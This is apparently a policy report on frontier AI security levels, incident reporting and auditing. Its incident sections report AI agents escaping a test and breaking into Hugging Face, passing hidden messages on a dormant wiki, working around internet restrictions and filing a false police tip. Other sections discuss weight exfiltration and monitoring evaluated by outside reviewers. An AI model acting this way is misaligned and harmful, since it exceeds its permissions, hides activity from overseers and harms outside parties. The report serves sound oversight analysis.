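The attacker in the draft is comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years and up to $1 billion on an operation. To stop such an attacker, developers would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated systems that run only approved code, inside a network with no outside connection. Each enclave would have to be in a single building. Large transfers between buildings would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which could make it impossible to train one model across distant data centres. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question, and they are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

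A network with no outside connection suits a model that does research inside the company, which is the draft's main use case, but not a chatbot. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes level 5 data centres for running trained models, with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction across certain boundaries. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the 2024 report, has called for a national programme to reach the top level (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*).

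A standard for level 3 would be useful sooner, because more companies could meet it. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026) lists a talk by a RAND researcher on a "RAND SL3 Standard" and one by CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, on a framework for data-centre security.

### What "we meet level 3" leaves out

A developer that states it meets level 3 is telling readers that it expects to withstand a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee but not a determined state. This information is useful to a hospital that wants to buy the model or an official worried about foreign spies. The evaluation group METR has written model safety frameworks for developers to adapt, and their wording matters. One version, *Safety Security Framework*, calls for "at least RAND SL3 security goals". The summary in the August 2025 version, *Safety Security Framework* (2025), calls for protection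 against "threat actors", a term that by itself doesn't specify how capable those attackers are.

A company that only states its security level doesn't reveal who checked the claim. RAND's list for level 3 includes tests by an elite outside team with access to the company's designs and code, but RAND doesn't verify that anyone has run them. Thiergart and colleagues let the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve a facility, whereas government agencies approve buildings that hold classified intelligence. Outsiders wouldn't have much reason to trust a claim to level 5 unless someone outside the company gave the approval.

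It is also unclear which systems the statement covers. RAND considered five settings: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and copies that run on a customer's premises. One poorly guarded copy in any of these settings can defeat the defences in all the others. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. A developer might meet level 3 in its main data centre but fall far short of it on those laptops.

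Protection against insiders is another gap. Level 2 does not cover them, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Level 3 covers employees, but a company might claim Level 3 while excluding the few people with the most access. RAND also considers only human attackers. Thiergart and colleagues count an AI model that tries to copy itself out as an insider, but their draft has no defences specific to that threat. The omission has looked more serious since July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test.

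The levels concern only the theft or imitation of weights. They don't measure whether an attacker could poison the training data, shut down the service or learn how the developer trains its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of five levels for protecting training methods, because an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation.

A better disclosure would need only a few more sentences:

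> From March to August 2026, every copy of the weights of our two most capable models met RAND's Security Level 3, including the copies at our cloud provider. This covers all employees, but we have not tested our defences against our own models. An outside firm with full access to our designs tested our defences in July and found one serious gap, which we have closed.

The disclosure should also name the firm. The dates matter because the defences and the standards behind them change. For example, RAND's level 2 requires companies to follow NIST's framework for secure software, and NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2 is Available for Public Comment* announces a draft revision of that framework.

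### What the EU, California and the technical baselines require

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closest to requiring this kind of disclosure, although only the AI Office receives it. A signatory must set a "Security Goal" in which it names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, among them AI models, and outside groups comparable to ten professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. This minimum is similar to RAND's level 3. RAND's level 2 wouldn't meet it because that level leaves out insiders.

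In its Model Report, the signatory must then describe all its security measures and how they meet the goal, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's report. The Code lists expected measures, such as a register of every device that stores the weights, strong encryption and background checks. A signatory can replace one of these if it explains how the alternative achieves the same purpose. The rules don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download.

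The Code is weaker on outside checking. It lists regular independent security reviews as a measure for companies whose "internal expertise is inadequate", and a company is unlikely to judge its own expertise inadequate. The AI Office receives any such review only as far as confidentiality allows.

The Code doesn't expressly require the short public summary to state the Security Goal, so readers might learn that a company encrypts its weights but not which attackers it expects to stop. The expected attackers would be more useful for readers to know than the encryption, and less helpful to a thief.

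SB 53, by contrast, requires its main disclosure to be public. Under the text AGORA reproduces, a large developer's framework must describe its practices for protecting unreleased weights from "internal or external parties". That wording covers employees, and tampering as well as theft. But the act sets no minimum level of security and doesn't require developers to say which attackers they can stop, so a company with poor security complies if it describes its practices accurately and follows them.

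"Unreleased" is also ambiguous. If millions of people use a chatbot but nobody outside the company can download its weights, the company might still argue that it has released the model. It makes more sense to treat those weights as unreleased, since they are among the most valuable to steal.

Still, SB 53 could give a RAND level some legal force. If a developer claims to meet level 3 while it knows that unprotected copies of the model weights are on laptops, it risks a penalty for misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. A developer that writes only that its security is "appropriate" risks much less, so the law again gives developers a reason to be vague.

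The technical baselines cover a wider range of systems and address weights less specifically. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, and the government intended it as the basis for a standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. ETSI published a first version in 2025 as TS 104 223 and then turned it into a European standard, EN 304 223. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), developers following the UK code should analyse AI-specific threats such as poisoned data, check their suppliers and keep an audit trail. An inspector can examine the audit trail, but keeping one doesn't inform the public about how secure the company is.

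NIST's catalogue SP 800-53 is for organisations in general. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) is specific to AI, but developers can't certify against it because in July it was still a first public draft that analysed gaps and made some basic recommendations. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, links the draft to the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security AI data centres.

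### What five developers say about themselves

Leading American developers differ widely in how much they disclose. Most of the statements below come from frameworks published in 2025. SB 53 requires the companies to review their frameworks every year, so they may have revised the wording since.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework used RAND's scale directly. It recommended level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate that research. These recommendations are easy to compare with other companies' targets, but they apply to models that reach a certain ability, so they don't show which level Google meets today.

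Anthropic wrote its own definition. Under the security standard it first applied in May 2025, the company aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It said this covers attackers such as criminal groups and corporate spies but excludes others, including states that specifically target the company. It also reported using more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data. Its account was the most informative of the five, partly because it disclosed exclusions. One exclusion is awkward because Anthropic added it in the same month it first applied the standard, narrowing its promise about insiders to leave out sophisticated ones.

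OpenAI's framework lists types of protection, such as access controls, encryption and outside audits, without linking them to a RAND level. The company has given more detail about some changes, such as the protections it added when GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level. These disclosures show that security improved, but not whether it would now stop a foreign intelligence service.

Meta and xAI were the vaguest. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to restrict access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts and to prevent theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which lets the company decide how much security is worth paying for. In its August 2025 framework, xAI claimed its security was enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker. This claim names a type of attacker and roughly corresponds to level 2 or 3, but xAI offered little evidence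 for it.

None of these statements lets an outsider confirm the company's actual level. The AI Office may know more from its August requests for information.

### Does disclosure help the thief?

Developers have a good reason to keep some security details secret. An attacker who knows which employees can approve access to the weights knows whom to bribe, and one who knows the supplier of the cooling system has another possible way in. RAND's level 4 defences include classifying the details of the security system as sensitive, and RAND accepts that companies have security information they can't responsibly share.

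The risk of helping attackers is a weak argument for hiding the security level itself. RAND has already published long lists of attacks and defences, so a professional attacker won't be surprised that a company uses encryption or limits outgoing data. The name of an auditor or the date of a test wouldn't help much either. The exact limit on outgoing data might help, because a thief could stay just below it.

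Disclosure is difficult when a company falls short, because admitting that it meets only level 2 shows criminal groups that an attack is worth the effort. The company could tell the government at once and publish the finding after fixing the problem, as it would with a software flaw. But it would need a deadline for publishing, since a company that never reached level 3 could otherwise stay silent for years.

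Other industries certify security without publishing the details. Under the Common Criteria, an international system for evaluating IT products, a licensed laboratory examines a product and a national body issues a certificate stating which requirements the product met. The full test report can remain confidential. In April, ISO (2026) published a new edition of the part of the Common Criteria that contains predefined packages of requirements, which are used much like security levels.

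An AI developer is harder to certify than a smart card because the Common Criteria apply to a specific version of a product, and a developer is always hiring people, moving weights and renting new data centres. A certificate would have to expire quickly, perhaps after six months, and lapse if the company moved the weights somewhere the assessor hadn't seen. Certification can also encourage companies to meet the listed requirements and neglect their own weak points, which RAND recognises as a risk of any prescriptive framework.

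Assessors are also a security risk, because they need access to the secrets they are checking and an attacker could bribe them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that security concerns shouldn't block outside safety evaluations. It recommends shared controls, such as giving each evaluator only the access they need. The same approach would work for security assessments. An assessor can inspect the register of copies and try to steal a dummy file the same size as the weights, without handling the real weights.

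## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: when incidents must be disclosed

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The public learned about it from the two companies' blog posts, which no AI law had required. Reporting laws would hardly have sped up disclosure, because their deadlines start when a developer discovers a serious incident, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice this one.

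### Who learned what, and when

Many of the dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which the company published on 26 August.

| Date | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | An agent was using an improvised message board, and there had been forbidden internet access |
| By 8 July | JFrog, a software supplier | OpenAI's agents had exploited a flaw in its product |
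| By 16 July | Law enforcement | Someone had broken into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | The public | An AI agent had carried out the break-in, but nobody knew whose model it used |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's security staff | Their own models were responsible |
| By 21 July | Hugging Face | The same |
| 21 July | The public | The same |
| 28 July | The public | The models had also used accounts on four other services |
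| 26 August | The public | A detailed timeline and an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research |

The models got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) five days later, after closing the route the attacker had used. In it, the company advised users to replace their access tokens and promised to contact any affected customers directly. OpenAI had records of its agents' actions that would have helped Hugging Face investigate, but it didn't yet know that its agents were responsible.

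OpenAI (2026) first stated that its security team had discovered the activity internally. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI was unaware of the break-in until Hugging Face's post. OpenAI's later timeline largely reconciles the two accounts. An internal alert started its investigation on 19 July, three days after the post, and OpenAI took another day to connect the alert to Hugging Face.

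The late-May warning is more troubling. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' messages were, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests soon afterwards. A report to an outside body in May might have prompted someone to ask whether it was safe to continue the tests.

OpenAI's announcement made international news. In *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, Fatimah (2026) reported for Deutsche Welle that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the break-in "a significant security incident". But the public still lacked basic facts. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out that the two companies described the start of the attack differently. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given the attack's exact date and that OpenAI's president had avoided journalists' questions. OpenAI's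 update of 28 July did not name the four other services, although the company said it was notifying their owners.

### What governments knew

Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. However, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI also disclosed the incident to the AI Office. OpenAI's July statement doesn't mention this disclosure, so it is unclear whether the AI Office heard before the public did.

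Even a prompt report might not have satisfied Benifei, because companies report to the AI Office, which doesn't have to tell members of parliament what it receives. The Commission also didn't have its enforcement powers yet. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes an association of small technology companies that described Europe's response as "silence".

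In the United States, Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI had no general federal duty to report it. Merken and Scarcella explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026) that no federal law broadly requires developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. California officials believed that SB 53 did not require a report either.

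### Anthropic's false tip to the police

Merken and Scarcella mention that some of Anthropic's models had also hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes smaller cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

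In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Anthropic should have told the police about the tip before any other outsider, because they were best placed to judge whether it mattered. Anthropic can fairly argue that a tip in a spam folder did little damage, but it could not have known that without asking the police, and a more convincing tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person. None of the incident rules in the EU's Code, California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act requires a developer to notify an organisation affected by its model.

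### The reporting duties

Incident rules for AI developers are new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted such mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. These are the main rules in the EU and the two American states, along with two older kinds of American rule that can apply to any company:

| Rule | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Recipient | What the public learns |
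|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law; the Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" under the Act; under the Code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing automatically |
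| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of weights; or certain deception of the developer by a model | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case | An annual summary without companies' names, from 2027 |
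| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same as in California | 72 hours | Oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | At most, what the office includes in its annual reports |
| US securities rules | A cybersecurity incident at a public company that matters to investors | 4 business days after the company decides that it matters | Investors | The nature, scope, timing and likely impact of the incident |
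| US state data-breach laws | Exposure of certain personal information | Varies | The people affected, and sometimes regulators | Often only those people are told |

Summaries of these rules can mislead by leaving out a duty or a deadline. Merken and Scarcella describe California's rules on risk assessments but not its requirement to report incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the Code's deadlines of five and fifteen days but not the shorter one for infrastructure. The Act's own definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), does not list cybersecurity breaches. A hack would meet that definition only if it counted as, for example, serious harm to property, whereas companies that sign the Code accept a specific deadline for reporting one.

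California's deception category is the hardest to apply. It applies only when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that openly ignored an instruction would not meet this definition, even if the result were dangerous.

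### The July break-in under each rule

The break-in clearly doesn't meet most of the criteria in California's law. It injured nobody, and it came nowhere near causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The deception category comes closer to applying, because the models evaded OpenAI's controls and the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not deception of OpenAI. A regulator could argue that the evasion was deceptive and showed that a later model might cause a catastrophe. State officials evidently read the law more narrowly, and its wording gives them good grounds to. New York would probably reach the same conclusion.

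A law meant to warn officials about loss of control therefore did not cover the best-known case so far, mainly because it requires an injury. That requirement makes sense in a law about compensation but much less in one about warnings, which are meant to come before anyone is hurt.

In the EU, the break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories of the Code must report within five days of learning that their model was involved. That duty may not apply here, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and that the duty to report incidents is also tied to market access.

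But OpenAI's August account also implicates GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a public product. Agents running on Sol copied some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset. This gives the AI Office a much stronger argument that the duty applied, though Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers still dispute how far the Act reaches. Bastians and Herbosch consider the break-in reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. If the unreleased model had acted alone, the danger to Hugging Face would have been almost the same, but it would have been far less clear that the duty applied. This gap is serious because unreleased models can be very capable.

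Whether the two older kinds of American rule apply depends on who the victim is and what the models took. The securities rule applies only to public companies, and only if the incident matters to investors. Data-breach laws would require notices if the private data included the kinds of personal information those laws protect. Neither kind of rule is designed for disclosing that a developer has lost control of a model.

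Even if all three AI rules had applied, they would have changed little. OpenAI linked its models to the break-in on 20 July, which would have set deadlines of 23 July under New York's rule, 25 July under the Code and 4 August under California's. OpenAI had told Hugging Face and the public by 21 July. A shorter deadline would not have helped Hugging Face much, because most of the delay came before OpenAI understood what had happened.

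### When nothing is broken

Better monitoring would shorten the delay, as would a duty to report unauthorised behaviour before it causes damage. One incident shows why current rules don't produce such reports. OpenAI agents spent two months writing about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found the posts, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited by The Next Web.

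OpenAI filed an EU incident report about the wiki, but the Commission refused to say when. Nothing had been stolen and nobody had shown any measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if any. In the separate RubyGems case, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

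According to PYMNTS, OpenAI says the industry has no established standard for disclosing misalignment, meaning unintended behaviour by a model. That is a fair point, but a company doesn't need one to tell a website's owner that its agents have been using the site. OpenAI promised a disclosure framework within weeks of confirming the wiki incident.

The obvious objection to reporting near misses is that there would be too many reports. Models constantly look for shortcuts, most of them harmless, such as finding a test's answers on a public website. The AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff in July, so it could miss an important report among thousands of trivial ones. Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission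 of wrongdoing.

With a narrower trigger, developers would file far fewer reports. The rule could require them to report whenever a model gains access to someone else's system without permission, or keeps getting around restrictions on its internet access, even if it does no damage. They would tell the affected organisation as soon as they identified it, and the regulator within a few days. This would cover the July break-in, and also the wiki and the false tip if posting on a site counted as access. It might also have covered the warning signs in May, but the developer could have reported them only if it had recognised them.

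### When publication creates the risk

Publishing the basic facts of the July break-in, such as its date and whose models were responsible, helped potential victims and gave attackers very little. The technical details were more sensitive because they could help attackers exploit flaws that had not yet been repaired. OpenAI told the suppliers of the vulnerable software about the flaws its models had found so that they could repair them. That reason for secrecy mostly ends once users have installed the repairs.

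A weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and passwords, is harder to handle. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that they had found such weaknesses and told the US government, but had restricted access to the findings. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

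None of the three AI incident rules clearly covers such a discovery, because finding a weakness is not an incident until someone uses it. Yet the findings could matter more to the public than many break-ins. A software supplier can often repair a flaw in days, but banks, browsers and phones may all rely on the same cryptographic method, and replacing it everywhere can take years. An attacker can also record encrypted messages now and read them once a way to break the encryption is available. Publishing a working attack early could therefore do damage that later repairs would not undo.

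Complete secrecy is also risky, since a bank won't replace a cryptographic method it believes is safe. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays a report that the US National Security Agency wanted the companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

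Goldwasser's argument is strong, but it also implies that secrecy is useful only for a limited time. If another lab's model is likely to find the same weakness within a year, secrecy gives defenders at most a year to prepare, and only if they know they have to. The companies could give the full findings to the people who maintain the affected methods and to a few independent cryptographers bound to secrecy. The cryptographers could then publish whether they agree that there is no immediate threat, and by what date users should switch to something else. Even that announcement would give attackers a hint about where to look, so its timing should depend on how quickly the replacement can be ready.

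## Illinois's audit law and the White House Accord: checking what companies report

Nearly all the frameworks, system cards and incident reports described so far are developers' own accounts. Illinois is the first US state to require a regular outside check. Under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, an independent auditor must examine each large developer every year. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough. The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September, is voluntary, but it goes further by calling for outsiders to assess whether a company's safety controls work.

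### The audit clause in SB 315

Most of the act follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. As in California, a large developer is one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's summary written before the signing. The state's attorney general and its emergency-management agency enforce the act, and private citizens can't sue under it. The audit is the main new requirement, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it a significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

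Illinois's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). By then, developers will probably have replaced most of the models on sale today.

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the subjects that a framework must cover, including risk assessment, cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the risks of internal use. An auditor would presumably look for evidence that the company kept its promises on each subject. In the earlier example, the framework requires outside testing of any model that scores above 70% on a hacking test. Readers of the system card can see the score, but the auditor can also ask for the testers' contract and access dates, and might find that they started work three days after the launch.

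The audit makes such specific promises harder to break. But like SB 53, it still gives companies a reason to make vague ones, because an auditor can check almost nothing about a promise of "appropriate" testing.

An audit could still help with disputes that outsiders can't resolve. In the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have examined the indirect tests that led OpenAI to believe the model lacked long-range autonomy. But the auditor would have had to decide what the framework's disputed wording meant. A yearly audit might not have reported on that February release until the following winter, long after OpenAI had moved on to newer models.

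The auditor must be an independent third party, not the company's own safety staff. The act also sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results. Publication matters most to outsiders. A company has good reasons to keep test prompts and details of its defences confidential, but much weaker reasons to withhold the auditor's name, the promises the company broke, or which parts of the company the auditor didn't see. Without these facts, a hospital choosing a model would learn little from an audit report beyond the fact that an audit took place.

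### Six signatures and four layers

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for AI. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it recommends for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

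1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

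The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord's text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards, which may give them a large say in what their auditors look for.

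| | Illinois's SB 315 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | The six signatories |
| What the auditor assesses | Whether the company follows its own framework | Whether its internal controls work |
| Legal force | Binding, with yearly audits from 1 January 2028 | Voluntary |
| Who receives the findings | The act has rules on reporting and publication | A committee of the company's board |
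| What follows a breach | Enforcement by the state | Bad publicity |

The Accord's auditor has the more useful task of assessing whether a company's controls work. If a company runs its monitoring software exactly as its framework promises, but the software misses most misbehaviour, the company would pass a compliance audit and should fail the Accord's assessment.

But the Accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, how much the auditor can see, how often audits must take place or whether anyone outside the company learns the results. A company could claim to have kept its commitment after hiring a consultancy with no experience of AI, showing it some policy documents and sending its report to the board.

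### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic has already let outsiders review its claims without a law requiring it to. It publishes risk reports in which it argues that the danger from its models is low, and the nonprofit evaluation group METR has reviewed parts of them.

In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, suggested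 that the model couldn't do this kind of research.

A compliance audit might have missed all of this, because a company that promises only a risk assessment in its framework can comply by doing a weak one.

Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers the dangers of misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. On misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways it hasn't noticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if they were. The public version is redacted, but METR worked from the internal one.

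Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's findings on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

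The internal report contained examples, missing from the public version, that led METR's reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring. The reviewers' reason for agreeing with Anthropic is also short-lived, because it may not hold for a more capable model.

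This was a fairly light review. METR worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback, none of which altered METR's conclusions.

METR had much more access, including to extensive internal data, for two documents it published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An auditor checking compliance could reach a similar finding, but only against the threshold the company had set. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report.

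The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

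So METR learned more in November than in October, but could show readers less of the evidence behind its conclusions. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since evidence of what speeds up AI research could be useful to any rival. But readers have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### How much confidence an audit deserves

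The word "audited" can describe a few weeks with a chatbot or several years inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which tie an auditor's confidence to the length of the audit and the access it involves. These are the first three:

| Level | Length | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Typically a few weeks | Several versions of a model through its programming interface, plus some non-public information about that system |
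| 2: Moderate | Months at least | A partial view of the system's inner workings, extensive internal documents, staff interviews and some continuous monitoring |
| 3: High | Several years | Full access to the system's inner workings, more continuous monitoring and the authority to examine any area of concern |

METR's October review doesn't fit this scale neatly. The reviewers read an internal document that the public can't see, but the review did not involve access to the models, which even the lowest level includes.

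An example shows why access matters. A company promises that its software monitors every session in which an AI agent works on internal code. If an auditor picks 300 sessions at random and finds that the software monitored all of them, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of sessions. If it missed 1%, a random sample of 300 would include no missed sessions only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). But if the company runs a million sessions a month, nearly 10,000 of them could still go unmonitored.

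The calculation also assumes that the auditor chose the sample. If the company chose it, a clean result is very weak evidence. Either way, the sample shows only that the software was running. To test whether the software catches misbehaviour, the auditor would have to plant some, which requires the company's permission to interfere with working systems.

If auditors stated their assurance level, readers would not have to guess at this. An audit under the Illinois law or the Accord does not need a particular level to be useful, but readers should not take a report based on three weeks of limited access as assurance that the company could not have hidden a serious problem.

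### Testing by the government

Government testers don't depend on a developer's fees, and they may know things about weapons that private auditors don't. In August 2024, NIST announced that its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release, to study their abilities and risks. Government testing complements an audit under SB 315 because it can show that a model is dangerous even if its developer has kept every promise.

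A June 2026 executive order expanded the government's role. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the order has a 30-day review period for advanced models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A consultant cited in the article said Trump had delayed signing the draft after the industry opposed it. On the scale in *Frontier AI Auditing*, 30 days is about enough for limited assurance, while 90 days might have allowed something closer to moderate assurance.

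In August, the White House met leading AI companies and produced a voluntary framework for government testing, which it kept private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the White House to publish the framework, arguing that Congress needs it to write laws and that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews.

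The coalition is right about publication. The government has good reasons to keep individual test questions secret, especially those about weapons, but it could still explain in the framework which dangers it tests for and what happens when a model does badly. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether passing the government's tests is an achievement.

### Finding auditors, and something to audit against

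Many critics doubt that enough qualified auditors exist. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so. SE Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

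The shortage is serious for work like METR's, which requires people who understand both AI research and how a model might deceive its developer. It is less serious for an Illinois audit, much of which is comparing promises with records. Accounting and security firms already do similar work, few companies earn enough to be covered, and the auditors have until 2028 to prepare. The Accord's auditors would need more of METR's skills, because they have to judge whether a company's controls work.

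Payment and personal ties are a harder problem. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors face the same pressure, so they must follow strict independence rules. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that the research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees.

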